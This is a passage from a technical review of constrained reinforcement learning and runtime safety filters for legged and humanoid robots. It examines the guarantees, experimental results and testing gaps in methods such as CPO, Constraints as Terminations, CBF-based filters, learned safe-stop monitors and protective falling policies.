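Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. If, for example, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the extra term is 140. If each violating step has a cost of 1, even a policy that violates the constraint at every step has a discounted cost of at most 100, so the bound rules out no policy with these values. Actual errors are usually far smaller than the worst case, but CPO still exceeded its threshold in one of the simulated navigation tasks that Gao and colleagues ran. The algorithm also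 has to estimate both advantages from a finite batch of rollouts, and the proof doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

Like the return, the expected cost is an average over the simulated conditions. Suppose a tenth of the simulated floors are slippery, and a policy has a cost of 100 on those and 10 on the rest. Its expected cost is 19, which meets a budget of 25. In a building where every floor is slippery, the same policy would have a cost of 100 and exceed the budget.

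State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, applies the same kind of update to the largest violation in a rollout instead of the total. Its guarantee bounds the expected value of that largest violation, again with an approximation term, so the theorem allows some violations even when the limit is zero.

### A margin for the worst rollouts

The extreme-value method of Gao and colleagues builds on CPO by tightening the budget according to how bad the worst rollouts are. The algorithm runs the current policy, computes the mean episode cost and collects the rollouts that cost more than the mean. It fits the generalized Pareto curve to their excesses and reads off a margin:

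$$m = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(1 - \frac{\nu n}{N}\Big)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts, $N$ is the number above the mean, and $\nu$ is the share of all rollouts above the mean that the engineer wants the margin $m$ to cover. The constraint requires the mean plus $m$ to stay below $d$. Suppose 10 of 20 rollouts lie above the mean and $\nu$ is 0.4, which places the constraint at the 90th percentile. With $\sigma = 5$ and $\xi = 0.2$, the margin is 9.5, so a budget of $d = 25$ requires a mean of at most 15.5. With a heavier tail, $\xi = 0.5$, the margin grows to 12.4.

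In the experiments, the fit used about 20 samples plus rollouts from earlier policies, reweighted for the current one. That may be enough to guide training, but not to estimate how often rare accidents happen.

The paper describes the result as zero constraint violation, but the theorem guarantees only that the updated policy's expected cost stays within the budget if the margin is at least as large as CPO's approximation term. That term was 140 in the example above, so the margin would have to be larger than the whole budget. In the experiments, which were all simulated, zero violation means that the average cost curve stayed below the threshold of 25, so a policy with a cost of 24 in every episode would qualify.

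### Losing future reward after a violation

Constraints as Terminations (CaT), which Chane-Sane and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no separate estimate of future cost. A robot that breaks a limit loses part of the reward it would have collected afterwards. Let $c_i^{+}$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$ at one time step. The termination probability at that step is

$$\delta_t = \max_i\; p_i^{\max} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

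where $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent excess and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability that the engineer allows for that limit. (This $\delta_t$ has nothing to do with the size of CPO's trust region.) Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \Big(\prod_{t' \le t} (1-\delta_{t'})\Big) r_t\right]$$

The product is the probability that the episode would have lasted to step $t$. With a soft limit ($p_i^{\max} < 1$), the simulated robot keeps moving, and the algorithm scales down its rewards.

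With $p^{\max} = 0.25$ and $c^{\max} = 33$ N·m, the five overruns in trace one from the previous section (8, 23, 33, 21 and 5 N·m) reduce the survival probability to 47%, so the robot loses more than half of its later reward. The five 1 N·m overruns in trace two reduce it to 96%.

In *LoComposition*, a study of four-legged walking, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) compute the scale $c_i^{\max}$ as a moving average of the largest excess in each batch, so it changes during training. If training has brought the largest excess down to 1 N·m, trace two keeps only 24% of its later reward. Small violations therefore reduce the reward more once the large ones have gone. But because $\delta_t$ takes the maximum over all limits, a robot that breaks four limits at once loses no more reward than it would for the worst violation alone.

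Soft constraints do not forbid violations. If breaking a soft limit is expected to gain more reward than it loses, the best policy breaks it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees, and they treat a violation rate above zero as a normal result of the method.

CaT also assumes that the total reward is positive. If a step brings 1 point for tracking and a power penalty of 1.4, the total is −0.4, and a violation that multiplies the reward by zero raises it to 0. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the factor $1-\delta_t$ shrinks penalties along with rewards, so the penalty for using a lot of power is reduced exactly when the robot exceeds a torque limit. They therefore rewrite every penalty as a positive reward, such as $\exp(-P/\mu)$ for power $P$ with a scaling constant $\mu$. Kordos and colleagues subtract a power penalty,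 and their policy still had few violations, so the flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

Setting $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 makes a limit hard, because any violation removes all later reward. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (Kim, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) uses hard limits to train front flips on the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a bicycle robot with a heavy movable upper body. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), which gives the robot's weight as 23.5 kg, also uses hard limits for driving, hopping and jumping.

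Kim and colleagues chose hard limits because the robot can't recover from violating them. Too much current triggers a protective shutdown, which is disastrous mid-flip, and landing too fast can fracture the frame. An episode ends if the robot exceeds a limit on landing speed, mechanical power, joint position, motor torque or wheel speed, if its body hits the ground, or if it strays too far from the example motion it is imitating. Enforcing all of these limits strictly from the start would stop the robot from learning to flip, so the team begins with loose limits and tightens them gradually.

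Training with hard limits penalizes violations but may still fail to find a policy that avoids them. The final policy reached the time limit without a termination in 93% of simulated episodes. Under the same hard limits, a policy that imitated a cruder example motion did so in only 49%, mostly because it ran into the joint limits.

Training under a hard constraint can still favor a policy that accepts a small chance of violation in exchange for more task reward. Suppose a more aggressive gait has a 1% chance of violating the constraint and ending the episode halfway through. That risk lowers its expected return by about 0.5%, so training will prefer the gait if it earns 1% more reward while the episode lasts. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that a hard constraint leaves no possible trade-off against task reward, which is true when a violation is certain, but a policy often faces only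 a small chance of one.

### What the ablations measured

In an ablation, Kordos and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with and without soft limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, on body tilt, and on how abruptly the commands change. For each policy, they reported the share of time steps in violation for the limit and joint with the most violations. In simulation, this rate was 53.4% without the limits and 0.50% with them.

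That comparison favors the constrained policy, because the unconstrained policy's reward contained no term for the limits. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained with the same limits as reward penalties. That policy had a violation rate of 1.9%, about four times the constrained rate. It broke the torque limit about 15 times as often as the constrained policy, and its peak excess was 37.8 N·m, about 14 times as large. Since the limit was 20 N·m, the joint's torque peaked at almost 58 N·m.

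These figures also come from simulation. The penalty results are from three training runs instead of twelve, and they use the only penalty weight, of three tried, that produced a stable trot. A finer search might have found a better weight, but avoiding that search is one of the main reasons for using constraints.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. Their robot, a Go2 with an arm on its back, walks over lunar terrain and moves its gripper to a target pose. They compared a policy with all constraints against one with only the hard constraints, which forbid falls, forceful foot impacts and contact on any part except the feet. Each policy controlled 5,000 simulated robots for one 10-second episode on easy, rough ground. The table gives the share of time that the robots violated constraints.

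| Limit | Hard constraints only | All constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 13.92% | 0.006% |
| Hip and thigh torque | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Joint deviation from the normal posture | 38.60% | 6.45% |
| Body speed | 22.66% | 11.58% |
| Foot slip | 4.27% | 2.52% |

The effect varies widely between limits. Knee torque violations almost disappeared, but the hip and thigh limit made no difference, apparently because the task rarely requires that much torque. The fully constrained robot still exceeded its speed limit for more than a second of each 10-second episode. Violation rates also depend on the terrain. On hilly ground, the share of time above the speed limit rose from 11.66% at the easiest level to 15.14% at the hardest.

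The policy with all constraints broke no hard limits in the 5,000 episodes. The study's figures do not show how large the violations were, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Caution and retraining

Constrained training may make robots too cautious to do their work, and developers take precautions against this. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues start with a maximum termination probability of 5% and raise it to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the policy from becoming overly cautious early on. When Gao and colleagues replaced their fitted margin with a constant quantile constraint, the policy met the constraint but performed worse.

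Limits don't always reduce performance. The constrained walking policy in *LoComposition* handled harder terrain than the unconstrained version (average difficulty level 3.1 against 2.5) and followed its speed commands more closely. Where a limit does reduce performance, the cause may be the limit itself rather than the training. The lunar robot has a speed limit of 0.25 m/s and 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, so it can reach the farthest ones only by moving at the limit the whole time. A hand-written controller that obeyed the limit would have the same problem.

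A trained policy has its limits built in, so a weaker gearbox or a stricter rule means training again. This is practical for a single robot. The lunar policy took about 12 hours to train on one desktop graphics card. Because the limits are in physical units, the engineer can often change one number and keep the other settings. Kordos and colleagues moved their method to two larger robots, Spot and ANYmal C, by changing only the limits and scaling the energy penalty with the robot's mass. Both learned to cross rough ground in simulation, but their violation rates were 1.54% and 1.16%, two to three times the Go2's.

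The objection is stronger for testing, because retraining produces a new policy and the old test results don't apply to it. Retraining is also far too slow for a limit that changes during operation, such as a speed limit that drops when somebody walks up to the robot.

### What a tester may infer

When a developer describes a policy as "trained with constraints", a tester can infer that someone chose explicit limits and that the policy probably breaks them less often in the training simulator than it would without constrained training. The tester can't infer a violation rate, because the phrase could refer to a budget of 25 violating steps per episode, a soft limit that removes at most a quarter of the future reward at each step, or a hard limit that removes all of it. The developer therefore needs to state the method and settings, and to measure violations on the saved policy instead of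 quoting the training curve.

The tester also needs the list of limits used in training, because training doesn't teach the policy to respect a limit that was left out. In the lunar study, the constraints cover the legs and body but not the torque or speed of the arm's joints. The arm moves through free space in that task, and a low-level controller enforces its limits. If the same robot had to drill or tighten bolts, its training would provide no evidence about the forces in the arm.

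A low violation rate in simulation also does not guarantee a low rate on the physical robot. Kordos and colleagues tested two policies on a real Go2. Both were trained with the same limits, one with the energy penalty and one without, and their violation rates in simulation were 0.50% and 0.86%, respectively. The real robot then ran two obstacle courses, five times each with each policy. The policy with the energy penalty had violation rates of 1.2% and 0.9% on the two courses. The policy without it had rates of 14% and 15.7%, at least 16 times its simulated rate, and completed only three of its ten runs.

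The likely cause is its bounding gait, which keeps all four feet off the ground for about a quarter of the time and leaves little room for timing errors. In simulation, adding a 20-millisecond delay raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, compared with an increase from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s for the other policy. On a flat floor, the bounding policy succeeded in all five real trials with a violation rate of 0.7%, so testing it only there would not have revealed the problem.

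## Safety filters and fallback controllers that act while the policy runs

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks every command and changes any that would break a limit. Because the limits are settings in the filter, an engineer can tighten one while the robot is working, without retraining the policy. Some filters have a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only the limits written into the filter and depends on a good model of the robot. Those limits usually don't include keeping a two-legged robot upright, so engineers also need a fallback controller, which takes over when the robot has to stop or is about to fall.

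### A set that the robot never leaves

The guarantee concerns the safe set, which is every combination of joint positions and speeds that respects the limits. The set is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it always stays inside. To prove forward invariance, engineers describe the set with a function $h$ that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside, and require every command to keep $h$ from falling too fast. A function that makes this possible is called a control barrier function (CBF).

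Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built a filter called Acc-CBF-QP on this principle. For a joint with speed $\dot{q}$ and maximum speed $\dot{q}_{\max}$, they use

$$h = \dot{q}_{\max} - \dot{q}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} + \lambda h \ge 0$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The maximum speed doesn't change, so $dh/dt$ is minus the joint's acceleration $\ddot{q}$, and the condition becomes a cap on acceleration:

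$$\ddot{q} \le \lambda\,(\dot{q}_{\max} - \dot{q})$$

Suppose the speed limit is 10 rad/s and $\lambda$ is 20 per second. At 8 rad/s, the joint may accelerate at up to 40 rad/s². At 9.5 rad/s, the cap is 10 rad/s², and at 10 rad/s the joint may not speed up. If a knock pushes the joint to 11 rad/s, the joint must slow down at 20 rad/s² or more. The condition implies that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$, so a joint that starts below the limit can approach it but never cross it.

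Position limits are harder because a moving joint needs room to stop. The filter has to start braking before the joint reaches its limit $q_{\max}$, so the condition also involves the second derivative of $h$. It works out as

$$\ddot{q} \le -\lambda \dot{q} + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(q_{\max} - q)$$

where a larger $\zeta$ (at least 1) makes the joint brake earlier. With $\lambda = 20$ and $\zeta = 1$, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its limit and approaching at 1 rad/s must brake at 10 rad/s² or more. If it keeps to the cap, it never reaches the limit. But a joint that approaches at 2 rad/s from the same distance can keep to the cap and still pass the limit a tenth of a second later. The position guarantee therefore holds only for a joint that is moving slowly enough, given its distance from the limit, when the filter starts.

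Muraccioli and colleagues use the same kind of condition to keep parts of the robot's body a set distance apart.

### Choosing the closest permitted command

Each condition is a linear inequality in the joint accelerations. At every control step, the filter solves for the accelerations that satisfy all the inequalities and are as close as possible to those the policy's command would produce. This is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve it very quickly. For a single joint with a cap of 40 rad/s², the filter reduces a command that would produce 60 rad/s² to 40 and leaves one that would produce 30 unchanged.

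With many joints, "closest" needs a definition, because accelerating one joint also pulls on the others. Let $\tau_{RL}$ be the torques that result from the policy's command, $M$ the robot's inertia matrix, and $D$ the torques due to gravity, motion and outside forces. Muraccioli and colleagues tested two definitions:

$$\text{TorqueTask: } \min_{\ddot{q}} \big\| M\ddot{q} + D - \tau_{RL} \big\|^2 \qquad \text{FDTask: } \min_{\ddot{q}} \big\| \ddot{q} - M^{-1}(\tau_{RL} - D) \big\|^2$$

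TorqueTask keeps the torques close to the policy's. FDTask (for "forward dynamics") keeps the accelerations close to those that the policy's torques would have produced. When no limit prevents it, both reproduce the policy's command exactly.

On a real humanoid, TorqueTask changed the torques by 2.6 N·m on average, taking all joints together, and by 39.4 N·m at most. FDTask changed them by 12.4 N·m on average and 273.1 N·m at most. FDTask should preserve the accelerations better, and it did so by 14.3% in simulation but by only 0.9% on the robot, because it depends more on the model being accurate. The full calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds, within the 2.5 milliseconds between control steps.

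### What a model error does to the guarantee

The filter uses a model to predict how the robot will accelerate. To correct the prediction, an observer program compares the robot's actual motion with the model and estimates the forces that the model lacks. Some error always remains. If it never changes a joint's acceleration by more than $\bar{\delta}$, the speed condition becomes

$$h(t) \;\ge\; h(0)\,e^{-\lambda t} - \frac{\bar{\delta}}{\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\big)$$

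With an error of up to 10 rad/s² and $\lambda = 20$, the filter no longer guarantees that a joint stays within its speed limit, only that a joint starting within the limit exceeds it by at most 0.5 rad/s. A joint can overrun a position limit by up to about $4\zeta^2\bar{\delta}/\lambda^2$, which is 0.1 radians, or almost 6°, with these values and $\zeta = 1$. Engineers can allow for these overruns by setting the filter's limits that far inside the real ones.

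A larger $\lambda$ reduces the overrun, but it also lets the joint approach its limit faster and brake later, which may require more torque than the motor can produce.

In practice, $\bar{\delta}$ is hard to know. The proof assumes a known value, and Muraccioli and colleagues don't report a measured one for either of their robots. The error is probably largest when a foot hits the floor, because the observer takes a moment to register the impact. The theorem guarantees that the overrun is bounded, but the bound can't be calculated without a value for $\bar{\delta}$.

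The guarantee also fails when the quadratic program has no solution, for example when stopping a knee in time would take more torque than the limit allows.

### Proofs about the policy itself

Another approach is to prove that the policy never needs correcting. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) trains a policy with a buffer zone just inside the limit, where the policy must never push the robot closer to the limit. Within this zone, the neural network is forced to be affine (a linear function plus a constant). An affine function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so checking the corners covers every point in between. The check includes a margin for the robot's departure from linear behaviour, which the developer can estimate in a simulator. For a joint-speed limit of 10 rad/s, the zone might run from 9 to 10 rad/s, and the developer would check that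 the joint never accelerates there.

The finished policy needs no extra computation, but the proof holds only if the environment is deterministic and training ends with a policy that passes the check. The proof covers only limits of relative degree 1, where the command directly sets how fast the limited quantity changes. On a torque-controlled robot, this includes joint speed but not joint position or the distance to a person. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a seven-joint arm.

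The corner check also takes a lot of computation for complicated robots, because the number of corners doubles with each extra dimension. Seven joint positions and seven speeds make a 14-dimensional box, which has 16,384 corners. A humanoid with 19 joints and a freely moving body has 50 dimensions, which gives about $10^{15}$ corners.

Reachability analysis is more general. It computes the states from which a controller can reach a target without passing through an unsafe state, and it can account for the distance a joint needs to stop. But the standard methods evaluate a grid of states, and ten values in each of 50 dimensions would make $10^{50}$ grid points. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats exact calculation as impractical for humanoids. Another obstacle is that the equations of motion change every time a foot touches or leaves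 the ground.

A filter like Acc-CBF-QP avoids these calculations because it solves only for the robot's present state. But it doesn't plan ahead, so it can approve a series of permitted commands that leads to a state where no permitted command is left, or where the robot can no longer avoid falling.

### The filter on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues first tested their filter on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm, running a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. The arm moved back and forth between two targets 200 mm apart for ten cycles. The filter did not have to enforce any limit, and it shifted the arm's path by less than 0.5 mm relative to the path's usual variation. They then changed the reference posture from which the policy's commands are measured. Without the filter, the arm went past a joint limit and triggered a protective shutdown, but it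 stayed within the limit with either version of the filter.

The humanoid, a Unitree H1 with 19 joints, was a harder test. Its walking policy was trained with Constraints as Terminations, which cuts a robot's future reward after a violation. The training constrained joint positions, torques and collisions between the ankles. The filter enforced these constraints and added others on joint speed and other self-collisions.

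The manufacturer's model of the H1 differed in mass from the real robot by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team reduced the mismatch, but did not remove it, by adding known masses to the model and comparing its movements with the robot's. They used the corrected model for both training and the filter. The H1 accepts only position targets, so the filter has to convert each torque into the target that would make the robot's controller produce that torque.

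Each controller ran for about a minute in simulation and on the robot. The table gives violations per second, added up over all joints.

| Limit | Policy alone, simulation | Policy alone, real robot | TorqueTask, real robot | FDTask, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
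| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

In simulation, both versions of the filter reduced total violations to zero. Without a filter, the policy broke limits about three times as often on the real robot as in simulation, even though it had been trained with the torque limit that accounts for most of the violations.

The filter's 92% reduction on hardware (from 10.04 to 0.80) comes almost entirely from torque. Torque is the easiest quantity to limit, since one line of code could clip each motor command at its maximum, but the hardware comparison doesn't include a clipped policy. Joint speed is a better test of the barrier function, and the results there are much weaker. At a minute per run, the rates correspond to roughly 63 joint-speed violations without the filter, 48 with TorqueTask and 79 with FDTask. These differences could easily be due to chance, particularly if violations come in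 clusters. The rates also don't show how far the joints exceeded their speed limits, which is what the error bound concerns.

### Fewer violations, but the robot still falls

Muraccioli and colleagues also ran 200 simulated trials per controller on flat ground, with the same random starting conditions for each. They commanded the robot to walk fast and used a policy trained with a smaller safety margin between the ankles. A trial ended after 60 seconds, or earlier if the robot fell, exceeded a joint limit by 1° or a speed limit by 5%, or brought two body parts within 1 mm of each other.

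Without the filter, 84% of trials ended with a joint-limit violation and 16% with a self-collision. The median trial lasted 2.59 seconds, and clipping the torque made no difference. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall instead, after a median of 2.96 seconds with FDTask and 3.10 seconds with TorqueTask.

The longer survival does not mean that the filter improved the robot's balance, because unfiltered trials stopped at the first violation, often before the robot had time to fall. When the team let the unfiltered robot continue after violations, it stayed up for about as long as the filtered one. The filter kept the joints within their limits without making the robot fall sooner, which helps protect the gearbox but leaves the danger to someone standing next to the robot unchanged.

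The team also tested the filter on rough ground, scattering rotated boxes over the floor and using the policy that had walked on the real robot. The quadratic program now had no solution in about 5% of cases with TorqueTask and 11% with FDTask. When this happens, the filter needs its own fallback. The team tried damping, in which the motors only resist motion, and returning to the policy's own commands with the torque clipped. Neither was clearly better, and all the controllers lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds.

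The filter was also worse at preventing limit violations there than on flat ground. Joint violations ended 79% of the unfiltered trials, while falls ended between 42% and 53% of the filtered ones. Few trials reached 60 seconds, so many of the remaining filtered trials must have ended in a violation or a self-collision. The zero violations on flat ground therefore may not hold on other terrain.

### Why an emergency stop cannot simply cut the power

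A stop button can make a factory arm safe by cutting its power, because the brakes then hold the arm still, but a walking humanoid collapses without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap: machinery standards assume that a machine is safe without power, but a humanoid has to keep balancing to stop safely.

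In one work cell, a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, carries a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety controller sends a wireless message to the robot, and a program on the robot's computer tells the walking policy to stand still. The robot is also supposed to stand still if the connection fails. In both cases the emergency stop depends on the walking policy, so it may not work if a failure of that policy is the reason for stopping.

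In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, the parts that detect and process a stop request have a combined rate of about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. The pair of switches that then cut the power also has a known failure rate. Ding and colleagues cannot give a failure rate for the humanoid's response, because it relies on a balancing policy and a computer without a safety rating.

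Even a good stopping controller fails from some states. A robot standing on both feet can usually stop, while one in mid-stride with its weight far forward may have to take another step first. Sun and colleagues define the chance of a safe stop from state $x$ as

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr\big(\text{the robot reaches a stable stance within } T_{\max} \text{ and violates no safety condition on the way} \mid x\big)$$

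One method estimates the probability that a fallback controller can stop the robot without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation. It simulates the fallback controller starting from states taken from the robot's normal work and records whether each stop succeeds. A neural network learns to predict the outcome. Most states during normal work are easy to stop from, so the method concentrates new simulations on states where the network's predictions are poor. While the robot works, the network can trigger a stop as soon as the predicted probability of success drops below a threshold, before a safe stop becomes impossible.

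The probability applies to one fallback controller. A mid-stride state that is safe with that controller might be unsafe with another. The most dangerous error is to predict that a stop will work when it won't.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tests a learned stopping policy on a simulated G1. The robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, taken from motion-capture recordings not used in training, and failed from about 6,500. The accompanying predictor had a false-positive rate of 3.89% and a precision of 99.78%. These figures are consistent with each other if a "positive" is a state from which the predictor expects the stop to work. In that case, it wrongly expected success in about one in 26 of the states where stopping failed.

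The 96.4% does not measure how often an emergency stop would work in a factory. People press stop buttons after something has gone wrong, when the robot may be in a worse position than in a typical motion-capture recording.

### Falling with less damage

When a robot can neither continue nor stop, it can still try to fall in a way that limits damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fall predictor with a policy trained to protect the robot as it falls. The researchers made a simulated G1 fall by pushing it, tripping it, making its feet slip, corrupting its sensor readings, delaying its commands by up to 200 milliseconds and changing its physical properties. They trained the predictor on recordings of these falls. Training penalizes the protective policy for hard impacts, especially on the head and hands, and for overloading the joints.

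In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy was compared with leaving the walking policy on and with switching the motors to damping. The table shows the highest value in each fall, averaged across falls.

| Measure | Walking policy stays on | Damping | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Force inside a joint | 4,096 N | 2,844 N | 1,361 N |
| Contact force with the ground | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
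| Contact on the head or hands | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

SafeFall reduced these torques and forces by 78.4%, 66.8% and 68.3% compared with the walking policy, which is a weak baseline because it keeps trying to walk while the robot falls. Compared with damping, which requires no training, the reductions were 57%, 52% and 59%. Even with SafeFall, the most heavily loaded joint reached 2.47 times its rated torque on average. Meng and colleagues consider this acceptable because motors can usually withstand three to five times their rated torque briefly.

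The evidence from the physical robot is more limited. A real G1 was pushed, tripped at 3 m/s and made to step off a 30 cm platform. The reported peak impulse was 286.1 N·s, compared with 367.1 N·s for damping, a reduction of 22.1%. Forces inside the joints were not measured on hardware, so the larger reductions remain simulation results. The system also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, not on stairs, where a fall is likely to do the most damage.

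False alarms need a separate test, because each one makes a stable robot drop to the floor. One version of the predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so evenly spread errors would cause a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Real errors probably cluster around pushes and stumbles, which would make false alarms much rarer in calm walking. The real robot had no false alarms in a series of controlled pushes, but a factory would need to know the rate per hour of normal work.

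Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arranged their falls in a grid, which makes it easier to see what the tests cover:

| Situation | What varies | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Push while standing | 3 forces (350, 550 and 750 N), 8 directions, 3 body parts | 72 |
| Push of 750 N while walking | 3 speeds (0.15, 0.4 and 0.75 m/s), 8 directions, 3 body parts | 72 |
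| Motor failure while walking | 6 joints of the left leg, 3 speeds | 18 |

They simulated each combination about 100 times for each of four controllers, and measured contact forces, the energy of the moving body parts and how hard the joints hit their end stops. Setting all torques to zero, which is roughly what cutting the power does, gave the worst results on all three measures. The learned falling policy braced with bent arms and had the lowest contact forces and energy, but holding the default posture was gentler on the joints' end stops.

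The grid does not include pushes during a turn, stairs or arm failures. For the hardware tests, Shi and colleagues show pictures and videos of a G1 bracing itself after a push, but no force measurements. They switched to the falling policy at the moment of the push, so the demonstration did not test whether the robot can detect a fall in time.

Both falling policies were trained to protect the robot, and neither study put a person or an object in the robot's path. A policy that has learned to land the robot on its torso and elbows would do so even if a person were underneath.

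### Walking with a broken motor

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, to keep walking after one joint loses power (*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*). The policy doesn't receive a fault signal and has to infer the failure from recent joint positions and body motion. During training, a random joint fails at a random moment. The failed joint keeps 25% of its torque at first, and this share falls towards zero as the robot learns to cope.

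Gravina and colleagues simulated 1,024 robots on stepped terrain for each policy. A random joint failed after 5 seconds, and they measured how long each robot stayed up over the next 20 seconds and how closely it followed its commands. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle and often forced the robot to walk on three legs. The physical Kyon robot also kept walking on a flat floor after losing power in a rear knee. They don't report how many attempts they made, so the demonstration shows that the robot can do this but not how often it succeeds.

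Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, gave the Unitree Go2 a policy with a separate part for each type of failure, and a network that detects which failure has occurred. They compared it with an ordinary policy on 8,192 simulated robots with no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, or two failed hind legs. Their design earned more reward whenever a leg had failed, most clearly when two had.

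Reward is an even weaker measure of safety here than usual, because the reward function changes with the fault. When two legs are disabled, Turrisi and colleagues remove the penalty for the trunk touching the ground, since the robot has to drag itself along. This makes sense on another planet, where nobody can repair the robot. In a warehouse, a robot that drags itself on two legs towards people may be more dangerous than one that lies down. They also showed a real Go2 crossing rocks on three legs and dragging itself over flat ground with both hind legs disabled, but again gave no trial counts or violation rates.

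Gravina et al. and Shi et al. simulate a motor that goes limp. A jammed joint instead holds the leg rigid, so it needs a separate test.

### Why the parts have to be tested together

A robot can be unsafe even if its policy, filter and fallback controller each work well when tested separately, because the fallback controller has to start from whatever state the policy and filter leave the robot in. Suppose a stopping controller succeeds in 99% of separate tests that start from ordinary walking states, but in only 60% of cases where the filter's optimization problem has no solution. If the robot uses the controller only in those cases, about 40% of its stops will fail.

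Changing one part of the system can also affect whether the others work. When Meng and colleagues replaced the walking policy with one that had a different gait, the protective policy still roughly halved the peak forces compared with damping, but they had to retrain the fall predictor. A software update that changes only how the robot walks can therefore disable its fall protection. Replacing the fallback controller requires a new estimate of which states allow a safe stop. A stricter limit in the filter changes how the robot moves, which changes the states from which it has to stop.

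The filter could obstruct the fallback controller. A protective fall relies on fast arm movements close to the body, and a filter that enforces joint-speed limits and minimum distances between body parts might slow the arms as they reach for the floor. Turning the filter off when a fall is detected would avoid this, but every false detection would also remove the limits. None of these studies tested the filter and fallback controller together. Muraccioli and colleagues ran their filter with working motors and no trained falling policy, while the fall and motor-failure studies had no filter of this kind.

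Testers should therefore test the complete system that will run on the robot: the policy, the filter and the fallback controller, with the same settings and switching rules. They need to press the stop button while the robot is in mid-stride, disable motors during a run and create situations in which the filter has no solution. They should record violations, falls and false alarms separately, because Acc-CBF-QP on flat ground would have no violations even though the robot fell in every trial.

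## Simulated test runs scored for safety as well as success

A simulator can record every contact force, joint torque and object position while a policy runs, so testers can check for safety violations without breaking anything. Several recent benchmarks score simulated robot arms this way and report safety separately from success. The two scores often differ widely. Even policies that complete more than 90% of their tasks break safety limits in 18–28% of their runs.

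### How a monitored test run works

Testers first fix the scenarios, including each object's starting position, the random seed and the time limit. They run every policy on the same scenarios, so none gets an easier layout by luck. A program logs the signals at every control step, and a scoring program later checks them against the limits that fit the task. The testers report success and safety as separate numbers.

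Fan and colleagues added this kind of scoring to LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for a Franka arm, and RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of kitchen tasks for the same arm on a mobile base. Their logging doesn't change the tasks, the policy's inputs or the definition of success, so the success rates stay comparable with published ones. Twenty times a second, the log records where each object is, which bodies are touching and how hard, and the torque in each joint. It also labels each body as robot, target, furniture or neighbouring object, so the scoring program can distinguish a gripper that hits a cupboard from an arm that hits itself.

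The benchmark has eight families of constraints, but neither simulator setup provides the signals for all of them.

| What the limit covers | Limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm or gripper against furniture | 200 N | No signal | Yes |
| Held object against furniture | 200 N | No signal | Yes |
| Hardest contact of any kind | 200 N | Yes | Yes |
| Movement of a neighbouring object | 5 mm | Yes | Yes |
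| Tilt of a held object in transit | 15° | Yes | Yes |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Yes | No signal |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | Yes | Yes |
| Arm touching itself | Never | Yes | Yes |

A run counts as safe if it meets every limit that applies to its task, which is four or five limits on average.

Because the scoring uses stored logs, a tester can change a limit without rerunning the policy. Fan and colleagues scored 600 stored runs against all the existing limits and a new one in 1.3 seconds on a single processor core. This works only for signals in the logs. A limit on spilled water, for example, would require new runs in a simulator that models water.

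### High success rates with frequent violations

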